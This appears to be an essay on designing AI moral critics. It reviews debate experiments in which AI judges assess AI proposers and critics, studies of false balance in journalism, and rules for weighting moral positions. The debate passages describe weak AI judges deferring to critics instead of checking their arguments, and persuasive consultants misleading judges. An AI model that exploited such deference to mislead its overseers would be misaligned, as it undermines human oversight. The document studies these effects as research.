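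Asking a question on which one side must be right, such as "may she keep the house, yes or no?", solves only part of the problem. One critic will have the correct conclusion, but both may give bad reasons. The defender might argue that promises to the dying never bind anyone. If the woman accepts this, she may be right about the house and wrong about the next deathbed promise. In a coding test, a correct answer with a bad explanation still counts as correct, but a moral critic affects the commitments the user takes to other cases.

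In a follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (revised June 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal got better results for debate using stronger models and a different format. One model proposed a solution, a second chose whether to agree or disagree with it, and a judge decided whether it was correct. On logic puzzles, the judge was about 11 points more accurate with this format than with consultancy, both when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6 and when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting wrong solutions. Without a critic, Opus 4.5 had agreed with the consultant every time.

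Judges below a certain level of ability gained little or nothing. On code, for example, Qwen3-4B showed no clear improvement. Elasky and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the weaker judges summarised the critic's argument instead of checking it. Weak judges may therefore have contributed a lot to the earlier failure, but the follow-up also changed the format, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't isolate the effect of ability.

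The judges in the follow-up relied heavily on the critic, which matters for moral critics. When Qwen3.5-35B was the judge, its recall (the share of cases it catches) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Harder questions probably explain some of that gap, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge mostly just accepted the critic's verdict, despite instructions to check the solution for itself.

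Rebuttals added almost nothing. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement did about as well as those who read the full exchange. If people judge similarly, showing a user two short statements side by side would provide most of the benefit of a debate, with less of the back-and-forth that seems to have misled GPT-5-nano.

It is hard to say whether a human user would behave more like the strong judges or the weak ones. A judge checking code can work through a test case and see the program fail, but the woman has no equally clear way to test a claim about nursing and inheritance. Another reason for caution is that the human experiment on COVID-19 used GPT-4o, and newer models are likely to be more persuasive. In the 2024 experiments, greater persuasiveness helped judges in debate and hurt them in consultancy.

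### Assigned and sincere critics

One commenter on the post objected that the follow-up wasn't adversarial debate, because the critic could agree with the proposer, and that it looked more like an elaborate grader. The commenter has a point, but letting the critic agree may be useful. Elasky and Nakasako had already argued that advocates should be able to choose their positions, because developers shouldn't train models to argue deliberately for wrong answers. The freedom to agree also changes what a listener can learn from an objection.

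Psychologists have studied a similar difference in human groups, between devil's advocates, who are assigned to argue against the group, and dissenters who believe what they say. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, found that sincere dissenters prompted more and better solutions than any of the three versions of devil's advocate they tested. A plausible reason is that the group doesn't have to consider whether a devil's advocate might be right, because she would have objected anyway.

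The same reasoning applies to AI. If $D$ is the event that the critic objects to a user's view, then learning that it objected should change her odds as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{mistaken}\mid D)}{P(\text{sound}\mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{mistaken})}{P(\text{sound})}\times\frac{P(D\mid \text{mistaken})}{P(D\mid \text{sound})}$$

A critic assigned to the opposing side always objects, so the last fraction is 1 and the user can learn only from the content of the objection. If a critic free to agree objects to 80% of mistaken views and 20% of sound ones, the fraction is 4. A user who started at even odds should then think it 80% likely that she is mistaken, even before reading the argument.

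This makes the sincere critic more informative, but it also makes it an adviser again. A user who gives weight to the critic's choice to object is trusting its judgement, as the judges in the follow-up seem to have done. A developer can measure how often a code critic objects to good and bad solutions, and so how much to trust it. Nobody can measure those rates for moral views without first deciding which views are mistaken.

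An assigned critic avoids this, but people may take it less seriously. An experiment could measure how much less without deceiving anyone. Researchers would ask a model neutrally about a moral question and keep the cases in which it disagreed with the participant. They would then show every participant the same objection. They would tell half only that the model had been instructed to argue against their view, and tell the rest that it had also disagreed when asked neutrally. Since the objection is the same, any difference between the groups would come from how sincere the critic seemed.

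### Scoring without known answers

The results on COVID-19, code and logic all depend on an answer key, as does the evidence that debate can cope with a weak position. *Automated Fact-Checking of Climate Change Claims with Large Language Models* (2024) describes Climinator, a fact-checking tool in which a mediator model weighs the statements of several advocate models, drawing on sources such as the reports of the UN's climate panel. When its developers added an advocate for climate denial, the debates still converged on the scientific consensus because that consensus was well documented.

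Nobody can calculate a Brier score for the claim that the woman is morally allowed to keep the house. Researchers could treat the majority view, or the view of a panel of ethicists, as the correct answer, but critics would then score better for pushing users towards the accepted view. Researchers can only look for signs that a conversation went well or badly, and three measures of this seem workable.

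After the conversation, the user could write down the best argument for the view she rejects, and people who hold that view could say whether they would accept it as their own. In a stricter version, often called an ideological Turing test, they would read her argument alongside others written by people who hold the view and try to pick out hers. This would show whether opposing critics had taught her anything about the other side, or had only given her practice at defending her own.

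The test wouldn't show whether she had weighed the two cases well. With the limit of two points per critic in the earlier example, she could explain both displayed cases perfectly and still be at 50% instead of 94%. The test would also cover only the positions the critics had put to her, so it would leave out the widow who rents the ground floor. And people who hold a view may not agree on the best case for it. A religious opponent of abortion might reject a summary that a secular one would accept.

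Researchers could also test whether speaking order affects the result by having two groups of users hear the same critics in opposite orders. If 60% of one group and 45% of the other conclude that the woman should give up the house, the 15-point difference comes from the order, not the arguments. This is a realistic concern because Schwitzgebel and Cushman found an order effect with trolley cases. Debate experiments don't always vary the order. In the follow-up by Elasky and colleagues, when the proposer and critic spoke at the same time, the judge always read the proposer's speech first.

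Swapping the order can't reveal a consideration that is missing from both versions. To test selective critique more directly, researchers could collect a large set of sound objections, give each group a different random selection, and measure how far apart the groups' views end up. The difference would show how much the choice of objections steers people. But groups that ignored every objection would show no steering, so researchers would also need to check that users respond when they should. For instance, they could tell some users that the mother did change her will and see whether they reconsider.

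The third measure is whether the result lasts. Asking again after a few weeks would filter out people who were only going along with the critic or were briefly impressed by a clever example. But lasting is weak evidence that the change was good, since the effects of covert steering in Teng and colleagues' experiment lasted too. A user might also drop her new view within days because she talked to her brother and learned something, and that would count as a failure on this measure.

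Critics might have other benefits that none of these measures capture. Elasky and Nakasako noticed that their debates often exposed faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, which consultancy didn't, even though debate lowered the judges' scores. Moral questions are often ambiguous too. A debate about the house might show that one critic is discussing what the woman has a right to do, while the other is discussing what a good sister would do. She would then have a better question to answer, even if her answer came no closer to any standard.

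### Two small studies of value-based discussion

Few studies have tested anything like opposing moral critics on users, and the closest are small. In a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Dinner party conversations with an LLM*, Nguyen (2026) had eight people discuss contested statements with two AI agents. Alex, a risk-tolerant technology executive, judged actions by their outcomes, as utilitarians do. Bella, a human-rights lawyer, reasoned deontologically, from duties and rights. The topics included legalising drugs and the chemical castration of convicted rapists. Each participant had two conversations of up to seven minutes, one with the pair and one, on a different topic, with a single "helpful assistant". Every agent ran on OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-nano model.

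Participants rated the discussion with two agents higher for clear arguments and back-and-forth, at 2.75 on a four-point scale compared with 1.88 for the single assistant (p = 0.021). However, Nguyen chose to test this measure out of seven because it showed the largest gap, and the difference would not be significant after a standard correction for seven comparisons. The other differences were small. Participants felt slightly more challenged by the pair and slightly less informed. Hardly anyone changed their mind in either condition, although some said in interviews that they had started to think about aspects of the topic they had overlooked.

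Participants said that the agents repeated stock arguments, didn't engage with what people had said, and gave in too easily, though one felt attacked. Nguyen observed that the agents also deferred to each other. Nguyen then revised the prompts, switched to the somewhat stronger gpt-4o-mini, and brought back three participants. They found the agents less eager to agree, but one still complained that the arguments didn't develop, and the agents kept returning to their own talking points.

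Nguyen gave Alex and Bella opposing values but let each choose its own position at the start of the conversation, so they could end up agreeing. For example, a utilitarian and a deontologist may both favour legalising drugs, one because prohibition does more harm than good and the other because adults have a right to decide what they take. The user would then hear two kinds of argument for legalisation and none against it. Developers who want critics that disagree have to assign their conclusions as well as their values.

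Participants who knew little about their topic seemed to benefit more from the two agents, though this comparison rests on only a few conversations. If the pattern holds, the users who like the format best would also be the least able to notice what both agents had left out.

Ekşi's (2026) bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Can AI Make a “Thinking Partner” for Young Adults*, tested styles of criticism instead of numbers of critics. It compared a steelman partner, which gave the strongest arguments against a participant's view, with a Socratic partner, which only asked questions, and a neutral partner, which gave balanced information. Participants discussed whether individual lifestyle changes are a meaningful and necessary part of addressing climate change. All 159 participants were personas simulated by Llama 3.1 8B, the same small model that played the partners, so the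 results describe how this model responds to itself.

After five exchanges, average agreement with the statement had fallen by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale with the steelman partner, but had risen by 1.06 with the Socratic partner and 1.37 with the neutral one. These figures don't establish Ekşi's suggestion that an adversarial partner may provoke resistance rather than persuasion. If most personas began by agreeing with the statement, the steelman partner was arguing against it, and a fall in agreement means that it persuaded them. If the personas started on both sides, it pushed some towards agreement and others away from it, and these movements partly cancel out in the average. Measuring whether each persona moved towards or away from its partner's arguments would have distinguished these possibilities.

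The Socratic result would matter more if it held for people. After talking with a partner that only questioned their reasoning and made no arguments, the personas shifted by an average of a full point in one direction. They still rated their autonomy at 4.2 out of 5, about the same as in the other two groups, and nearly all of those who answered an open question said the partner had helped them think. An agreeable model would probably give that answer whatever the partner did. The low agreement between persona judges and real ones in the COVID-19 experiment is another reason not to use these ratings to predict how people would respond.

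## False balance: when equal treatment misleads

Opposing critics normally get equal space. If one side has a much weaker case, this can create false balance by making the two sides look equally well supported. A typical example is a news report that gives the same attention to the evidence that vaccines don't cause autism and to the claim that they do. The 2012 conference abstract *Effect of falsely balanced media coverage of the autism-vaccine controversy* defines false balance more narrowly, adding the condition that the report doesn't mention which side has stronger evidence.

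Equal time alone isn't false balance. A criminal court hears both prosecution and defence, and jurors know that it would do so however strong the evidence was. Equal time misleads only if the audience takes it as a sign of how good the two cases are. The argument against it therefore has two premises and a conclusion:

1. One position is better supported than the other.
2. People judge how well supported a position is partly by its share of the presentation.
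3. So equal presentation leads people to think that the two positions are closer in support than they are.

False balance can mislead people about the question itself or about what informed people think of it. Someone might wrongly believe that economists are split on carbon taxes and still be sure that carbon taxes work. Most experiments on false balance measure only one of these beliefs.

False balance is also a separate problem from missing arguments. The two-point limit misled the woman deciding about her mother's house because it hid four of the points against her. If she had learned from a note under the display that those four points existed, she could have corrected for them, though Premise 2 implies that she might not have corrected enough.

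### How balance came to look like bias

The charge of false balance became prominent through studies of climate journalism. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, sampled 636 news articles on global warming that four leading US newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that dealt with its causes, 53% gave "roughly equal attention" to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations could explain all the warming. Another 35% reported both views but emphasised the human contribution, an emphasis that came closest to what climate scientists were saying. The rest either stressed doubts about the human contribution (6%) or presented only the view that humans were contributing (6%).

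Boykoff and Boykoff attribute false balance to a professional norm rather than political bias. They cite earlier research suggesting that reporters quote both sides instead of checking a scientific claim, because they lack the time and expertise to check it. A developer who can't tell which of two moral views is right has the same reason to show both.

Counting articles can't show that readers were misled. John Fleck's blog post *The Media and Climate Change* (Inkstain, 2005) objects that surveys had repeatedly found strong public acceptance of the scientific consensus on greenhouse gases, despite the balanced coverage.

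The coverage has also changed. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, examined 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of 2,662 relevant articles, 90% represented the science accurately and 150, or just under 6%, were falsely balanced. The two studies covered different newspapers, and the later one included letters and editorials, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, journalists seem able to give up false balance when there is a clear consensus to report, but many moral questions have no such consensus.

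### What readers infer from two opposing voices

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four articles. One gave claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, two each gave only one side, and the fourth was about something else. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think experts were divided. *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (Northwestern University, 2022) describes a later study that reached a similar conclusion about climate coverage.

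These results don't isolate the effect of balance. The balanced article included claims that were missing from the article denying a link, and those claims may have persuaded readers. Readers also had no other information about what experts thought.

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, removed the second problem by telling participants exactly how many experts held each view. He showed each of 393 people one of four statements on which a panel of leading US economists had voted. The panel was nearly unanimous on two of them. On one, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than measures such as fuel-economy rules, and 2% disagreed. The panel was split on the other two. On one of these, 38% agreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs,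 and 36% disagreed. All participants saw the percentages, and some also saw one comment from an economist on each side.

On the nearly unanimous issues, people who saw the two comments as well as the percentages perceived less agreement among the economists than people who saw only the percentages. On the split issues, the comments made little difference. People who saw the comments on the nearly unanimous issues were also less likely to think that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. These effects were small, but they occurred even though the percentages were on the same screen as the comments.

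Koehler had already found something similar with films. Participants estimated a film's overall score from the number of positive, mixed and negative reviews. Those who also read excerpts from the best and worst reviews separated acclaimed films from mediocre ones less sharply. This effect was about 0.3 standard deviations in the first two film studies and 0.59 in a third, where participants had to read each excerpt to rate it. Users of a moral critic also have to read each objection to answer it, so the larger figure may be the better guide to how they would respond.

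After ten films, people who had read the opposing excerpts also thought that reviewers agreed less in general. A critic that presents two sides on every moral topic could plausibly have the same effect. Its users might conclude that people disagree about most moral questions, including those on which nearly everyone agrees.

Koehler discusses several possible explanations. One is that people are bad at allowing for how someone selected the evidence. In an earlier experiment he describes, people who watched an interview with a cruel prison guard formed a low opinion of guards in general, even when they knew that the researchers had picked him because he was unusually cruel. People may also divide a question into two sides and drift towards giving each 50%. Or hearing a disagreement may make them less sure of everything. His studies don't show which of these explanations is right.

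Kohl, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *The influence of weight of evidence strategies*, found that stating where experts stand can reduce some of the uncertainty that two-sided coverage creates. Koehler's results suggest that some uncertainty remains.

Koehler's participants were judging how much the economists agreed, though, and may not have changed their own views. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* cites several studies in which telling people about the scientific consensus on climate change did not change what they believed about the climate or which policies they supported. Koehler also chose topics on which few people would have strong opinions, and he leaves open how false balance affects people who do.

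### More advocates or a warning?

If people judge a view's support by its share of a presentation, giving the better-supported view a larger share should help. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) tested this in three experiments with 887 participants, reported in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*. Participants read about dysomeria, an invented disease, and learned that a recommended vaccine was available. They then watched a mock television discussion in which vaccine deniers questioned the vaccine's safety and the honesty of the health authorities. Some participants saw three advocates for vaccination and three deniers, while others saw five advocates and one denier. The advocates answered the deniers in some versions and stayed silent in others.

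The second and third experiments added forewarning, which means telling people before a discussion that its format may mislead them about how well supported each side is. Some participants first read a short general explanation of false balance, while the others read a text about data protection.

Everyone rated their attitude to the vaccination and their intention to get it before and after the discussion. In the last two experiments they also rated their confidence in the vaccine and the authorities. Schmid and colleagues then tested whether the larger panel or the warning reduced the damage that the discussion did to these ratings. The table gives p-values, where anything below 0.05 counts as statistically significant:

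| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 101 | 390 | 396 |
| Who could speak | One person per side | One person per side | The whole panel |
| 5:1 panel: attitude | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| 5:1 panel: intention | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 5:1 panel: confidence | not measured | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Warning: attitude | not tested | 0.006 | 0.29 |
| Warning: intention | not tested | below 0.001 | 0.009 |
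| Warning: confidence | not tested | 0.001 | 0.003 |

There was no evidence that outnumbering the deniers helped. In the first experiment, having an advocate answer the denier seemed to work slightly better, but this pattern disappeared in the two larger experiments. The warning helped on every measure in the second experiment and on two of three in the third.

The panel result doesn't fit premise 2 well. Participants had noticed who was on the panel, since at least 80% could recall the exact number on each side, and the results were the same among those who passed all the attention checks. But they don't seem to have treated the numbers as a sign of how much support each side had. Perhaps the damage came mostly from what the deniers said, which would have been equally persuasive on either panel.

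However, the larger panel had more advocates but no more arguments, because Schmid and colleagues divided the same arguments among the speakers even when everyone spoke. They mention an experiment by Yousif, Aboody and Keil in which a 4-to-1 split of statements did raise people's confidence in the majority position. This suggests that five AI critics sharing one argument would add little, while five with different arguments might add more. Any rule that gives positions unequal weight has to specify whether it increases the number of critics or the number of arguments.

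In the third experiment, answering the deniers had about seven times as large an effect on the intention to vaccinate as warning people about the format, on a standard measure of effect size. This is encouraging for designs that use opposing critics, although here the side that replied also had the evidence.

All the participants were university students, the disease was fictitious, and nobody checked how long the warning's benefit lasted. Participants may also have taken the warning as a hint about which answer the researchers wanted, though Schmid and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain much of the effect.

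A more serious limit for moral critique is that the experiments never tested a case in which both sides had good arguments. The warning may have helped people discount only weak arguments, or it may have made them discount any challenge to the recommended view. Both would have the same result with vaccines, because the weak arguments are the ones that challenge the recommendation. Users of a moral critic would have no official recommendation to show which side the warning was about, and many would probably apply it to the side they already disliked.

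### The facts inside a moral dispute

Boykoff and Boykoff also found that 78% of 367 articles on what should be done about global warming balanced cautious, voluntary measures against urgent, mandatory ones. They counted this as bias too, because scientists had called for immediate action. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) argues that this confuses what science has found with what people ought to do about it. It adds that Maxwell Boykoff separated the two in a 2008 article, describing the human contribution to warming as a matter of scientific consensus and the seriousness of the threat as a judgement call.

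This distinction suggests following the evidence on facts and giving moral positions equal space. The journalist Ross Gelbspan, whom Boykoff and Boykoff quote, held a similar view. He thought giving both sides equal weight was a basic check on bias in political and social disputes and caused problems only in science.

But most moral disputes also contain factual claims, and false balance about those can change a moral conclusion. Suppose a user opposes factory farming only because it causes pigs severe pain for the sake of cheaper meat. Her argument has a factual premise $F$, that the pigs feel this pain, and a moral premise $M$, that causing such pain for cheaper meat is wrong. If she is 95% sure of $F$ and 80% sure of $M$ given $F$, her confidence in the whole argument is

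$$P(F \wedge M) = P(F)\,P(M \mid F) = 0.95 \times 0.80 = 0.76.$$

A critic then gives equal space to the evidence that pigs feel pain and to someone who denies it, and her confidence in $F$ falls to 50%. This lowers her confidence in the argument to 40%, although nobody has challenged her moral premise.

Developers can prevent this without taking a side on the morality of farming. The critic can report what scientists think about pain in pigs and object only to the moral premise. It should also report real uncertainty. Whether insects feel pain is a much more open question, so an even display might be accurate there. Some claims are harder to sort as factual or moral, because calling something "cruel" or "harmful" both describes it and judges it.

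### Slavery, abortion and factory farming

The remaining kind of false balance, about the moral claim itself, depends on whether both premises hold, which varies from one moral question to another.

Defenders of slavery often relied on false factual claims, for instance that enslaved people were unable to govern themselves. Presenting those claims as open questions would be ordinary factual false balance. But someone could accept all the facts and still insist that some people's interests don't count. No experiment would refute him, yet a display that presented his view and its denial as equals would seem to misrepresent how good the two positions are. If so, premise 1 can be true of moral claims.

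Someone who read the display in private and decided that the question was close would have made a mistake. A sceptic could say that the display is wrong for another reason, that it insults people. That would explain why a broadcaster shouldn't show it, but not why the reader was mistaken.

But premise 2 looks weak here. Few users would become less sure that slavery was wrong after seeing two equal columns on it. They would more likely lose confidence in the critic. The greater risk is probably the cumulative one that Koehler's film results suggest.

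Premise 1 is in doubt in the case of abortion. Thoughtful people disagree about whether a fetus has a right to life, and about whether such a right would entitle it to the use of a woman's body. One side may have the better case, and equal space would then understate it. But people on both sides can make that complaint, and a developer would have to settle the abortion debate to know who was right. The designers could instead give both sides equal space and state that they don't know which is better supported, which is different from claiming that the two are equally well supported.

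It's also unclear what equal treatment would mean. If one critic argues that abortion is always permissible and another that it never is, they leave out everyone who distinguishes early abortions from late ones. Adding a third critic for that view cuts the other two from half of the debate each to a third. If people do drift towards the middle of the options they see, whoever chooses the options determines which position people drift towards.

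Factory farming is harder because different signs of support conflict. Most people buy its products, which suggests that they find it acceptable or haven't thought about it much. Yet many of them also believe it is wrong to make animals suffer for trivial reasons, and they may struggle to hold both views once a critic points out the conflict. Defenders can reply that animals matter far less than people, or that cheap food isn't trivial to a poor family. A developer who judged support by what people do would give defenders most of the space, while one who judged it by how well the arguments survive criticism might give critics most of it, so both could consider equal space false balance.

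False balance could do the most damage to users who have thought little about a question. A user who has never thought much about farming, for example, has less to weigh against a display that gives each side equal space, and she may take the equal space as evidence that the arguments are about equally strong.

### Is there a neutral measure of moral support?

A person can think that some moral positions are better supported than others without claiming that scientists could measure the difference. There are at least three ordinary signs that a position is weak. It may depend on false factual claims, force people to give up many other judgements they are more certain of, or appeal mainly to the people who benefit from it.

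*Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* offers a reason to take the third sign seriously. It argues that people should generally give more weight to expert claims that are widely agreed on, because one person's biases may cancel out another's. Biases cancel out only if they differ. Slave owners all had the same interest in the answer, so their agreement about slavery was worth little. The defence of slavery shows all three signs of weakness.

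Moral critique also makes sense only if some moral views can have more support than others, since a counterexample is supposed to count against a commitment. If nothing could count for or against a moral view, the user would have no reason to listen to objections.

A sceptic can accept this and still deny that anyone has a neutral way to measure support. To test a position against people's other judgements, for example, a developer has to decide which judgements count. In the footbridge case, many people feel strongly that pushing the man is wrong. A Kantian may treat this reaction as evidence against utilitarianism, while a utilitarian may dismiss it as a bias. Utilitarianism will look much weaker if the developer counts the reaction than if they dismiss it.

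The third sign has the same problem. To check whether a position appeals only to those who benefit, a developer has to know whose interests matter. Much of the disagreement in the other two disputes is about how much weight to give the interests of animals and fetuses, who can't give their opinion. The test works well for slavery because almost everyone now accepts that the interests of enslaved people counted, which many of slavery's defenders denied.

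Giving each moral view space in proportion to its current popularity would avoid the need to judge its merits, but popular opinion has been badly wrong before. In a society where most people accepted slavery, this approach would have given abolitionists very little space. Equal space would also have understated the case for abolition, but by less.

Somebody has to decide which positions get equal space, so equal space is not the last neutral choice that the sceptic may take it to be. Few developers would build a critic that defended slavery whenever a user condemned it, and leaving that defence out gives it a weight of zero.

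## How to decide what weight each moral position gets

A developer who builds opposing critics needs a weighting rule to set how much space, or how many critics, each position gets. The five main options are to give each position equal time, follow public opinion, follow specialist opinion, let the AI judge which side has the better arguments, or look for the presentation that both sides approve of equally.

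The death penalty is a good test case because the rules give different results for it. Suppose two opposing critics can make ten points in total, and the user believes that the state may execute murderers.

### Counting positions or counting people

Equal time would give her five points on each side. The developer doesn't have to judge any arguments, and users know in advance what they will get. The main objection is that equal time can create false balance. The result also depends on how the developer divides up the positions, as it did with abortion. For example, splitting the case against eating meat into vegetarianism and veganism raises its share from half to two-thirds without adding an argument.

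Weighting positions by their share of public opinion avoids this problem. If 30% of people think that eating meat is wrong, their side gets 30% of the space whether the developer counts them as one group or two. Supporters can add that this rule counts everyone once and doesn't impose the developer's values. But if 60% of the public favours the death penalty, the user would hear six points for it and four against, when she presumably asked for criticism to find out whether her view is right. A view's popularity is weak evidence that it's right, since many people have never thought hard about the question.

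Philosophers have usually thought harder. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the answers of 1,785 philosophers to a survey in 2020, although not everyone answered every question. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and the table leaves out "other":

| Question | Share who accepted or leaned towards each answer |
|---|---|
| Abortion in the first trimester, no special circumstances | Permissible 82%, impermissible 13% |
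| Capital punishment | Permissible 18%, impermissible 75% |
| Pushing a man off a footbridge to save five | Push 22%, don't push 56% |
| Eating animals and animal products | Both fine 48%, vegetarianism 26%, veganism 18% |
| Best general theory of ethics | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |

On capital punishment, these shares would give the user two points for her view and eight against. David Bourget and David Chalmers, who ran the survey, note that philosophers already appeal to the distribution of views in their field when "justifying which views should be taken seriously" (Daily Nous, *What Philosophers Believe*). Philosophers know the standard arguments and replies. They also split almost evenly between three general theories of ethics, and their agreement on abortion is somewhat more impressive because they reached it from such different starting points.

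But philosophers may share other biases. The respondents came mainly from North America, Europe and Australasia, and 67% leaned towards atheism, compared with 19% towards theism. A panel of theologians might well give different answers on abortion. Moral specialists may also not exist. About 26% of the respondents leaned towards moral anti-realism, roughly the view that there are no objective moral facts. Some of them may think that philosophers are more practised at arguing about what is right but have no special knowledge of it.

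### Letting the AI judge the arguments

A developer could ignore headcounts and have the AI give more space to whichever side it thinks has the better arguments. The case for this is that good arguments ought to change people's minds. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, makes that point in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), where he argues against defining a neutral AI as one that leaves people's political opinions unchanged. If a developer trained a model this way by penalising every shift in users' opinions, the model would learn to hide or distort whatever was most likely to change their minds, including true and relevant facts. Stray's point doesn't establish that the AI should decide which arguments are good, and he himself proposes something else.

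Teachers face a similar decision when they choose which questions to present as open. In 2008 the philosopher Michael Hand defended a test called the epistemic criterion, which goes back to work by Robert Dearden in 1981. Under this criterion, a teacher should present a question as open only if people can hold opposing views on it without going against reason. Otherwise, she should teach the correct answer as correct. Disagreement alone doesn't make a question open, since some people deny even that the Holocaust happened. The criterion also applies to moral questions, so a teacher can teach that slavery was wrong just as she teaches that the Earth is round.

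Hand's argument rests on the aim of making pupils rational. If a teacher treats a settled question as open, pupils may learn that it doesn't matter how good the arguments are. If she treats an open question as settled, they may learn to accept a view without adequate reasons.

The criterion has attracted plenty of criticism:

- Warnick and Smith, in *The Controversy Over Controversies*, accept that rationality is a goal but argue that learning to be rational has several dimensions. Whether a question is settled therefore doesn't determine whether the teacher should endorse an answer, and they propose an additional category called "soft-directive" teaching.
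- Cooling (2014), in *The Epistemic Criterion*, continues a dispute with Hand over using it as the only test of what is controversial.
- Sætra (2019), in *Teaching Controversial Issues*, argues that the whole debate about which criterion to use rests on false assumptions, and defends a pragmatic approach.

Others have defended the criterion, including Tillson, who offers what he calls a tempered defence in *When to Teach for Belief* (2017). Hand surveyed the objections in *Revisited* (2025) and still stands by it.

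For a moral critic, the epistemic criterion works best as a filter that the developer applies before any weighting. It would stop the critic from presenting slavery as an open question. The death penalty probably passes, since reasonable people could take either side, but the criterion doesn't determine how to divide the ten points. The developer could ask the AI for a graded judgement to set that split. If the AI assigned a 70% probability to the case against execution being stronger, it might give the user three points for execution and seven against.

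The user chose a critic over an adviser so that she wouldn't have to trust the AI's judgement. But while she can check each of the ten points, she can't check the 70%, which determines how many points she hears from each side. A widely used model would also make the same bad judgement with everyone, whereas a teacher's bad judgement affects only one class, whose pupils hear from other teachers too. And since moral questions have no answer key, the developer has no straightforward way to find out how often the AI's judgements are wrong.

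### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposes that on a controversial question, an AI should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with equal percentages of each side approving. This standard, which he calls maximum equal approval, doesn't require deciding who is right. He compares it to Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view.

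Let $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ be the approval that answer $y$ gets from the two sides. First, discard every answer that could be replaced by one that one side likes better and the other likes at least as much. The answers that are left form the Pareto frontier, $\mathcal{P}$. Then pick the one with the smallest gap:

$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} \left| s_1(y) - s_2(y) \right|$$

Both steps are necessary. An answer that everyone hates equally has no gap, but it won't be on the frontier if both sides prefer another answer. An answer that argues for only one side may be on the frontier because its supporters love it, but it will have a large gap.

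In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, gun control and the death penalty. For each issue, they took ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly partisan. They collected eight answers to each question, or 1,600 in all. Five were default answers from different AI models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, one for each side and a balanced one that gave each side a short paragraph of equal length. The researchers varied which side came first in the balanced answer.

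The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each gave their own position on four of the issues and rated one answer on each. They didn't know which model had written it. Ratings ran from 0 (strong disagreement with "I approve of this AI response") to 1 (strong agreement). The averages were:

| Answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
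| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The main result is that people who disagreed about an issue could still approve of the same answer. Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of issues, and no other type came closest on more than 15%. Grok's default answers also had almost no approval gap between the two sides, but both sides liked the balanced answers better. Compared with an answer that agreed with them, a balanced answer lowered people's approval by less than 10 points on average and barely changed how fair they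 thought the answer was.

Approval fell much more on some issues. On abortion, the more conservative side's approval was 26 points lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. On moving police funding to social services, the more liberal side's approval was 14 points lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people disapproving of an answer for including the other side at all. That is a problem for a moral critic, which has to present the other side to people who may not want to hear it.

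Few participants complained about false balance. Stray and colleagues had an AI model sort the written comments on the answers that people rated lowest. Complaints about false balance were more common in comments on balanced answers (10%) than on default answers (6%) or one-sided ones (7%). But only 4% of balanced answers received such low ratings, compared with 7% of default answers and 14% of one-sided ones. Multiplying these figures gives complaints about false balance in roughly 0.4% of all ratings of balanced answers, about the same as for default answers and less than half the rate for one-sided ones. One participant objected that there weren't two sides to school vouchers and that the supporters were simply wrong. Far more of the comments on the lowest-rated balanced answers (45%) criticized them for being one-sided.

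This doesn't show that the balanced answers were free of false balance. People who mistakenly conclude that two positions are equally well supported won't complain, because they haven't noticed the mistake. The experiment also measured what people thought of an answer, not what they believed afterwards. And Stray and colleagues deliberately chose issues on which the public is divided over values, so nobody rated a balanced answer about an issue like slavery.

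A more basic problem with using approval for moral critique is that the strongest objection to a view may also be the one its supporters least enjoy reading, so a developer who optimises for approval might end up with gentle critics. Stray and colleagues hope for the opposite, because they expect people to reject weak arguments for their own side and misleading arguments for the other, which would leave the strongest fair arguments for each. Their study didn't test this directly, since it compared whole answers rather than arguments of different strength.

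### One question, five critiques

The death penalty example now has a result for every rule except equal approval. Since the equal-length answer usually did best in the study, a reasonable guess is that equal approval would also give five points to each side. To see how much the rules matter, assume as in the house example that each point doubles the odds for its side, and that the user starts at even odds and considers only what she hears:

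| Rule | Points for execution | Points against | Her confidence that execution is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal time | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Public opinion (60% in favour) | 6 | 4 | 80% |
| Specialist opinion | 2 | 8 | 2% |
| The AI's judgement (70% against) | 3 | 7 | 6% |
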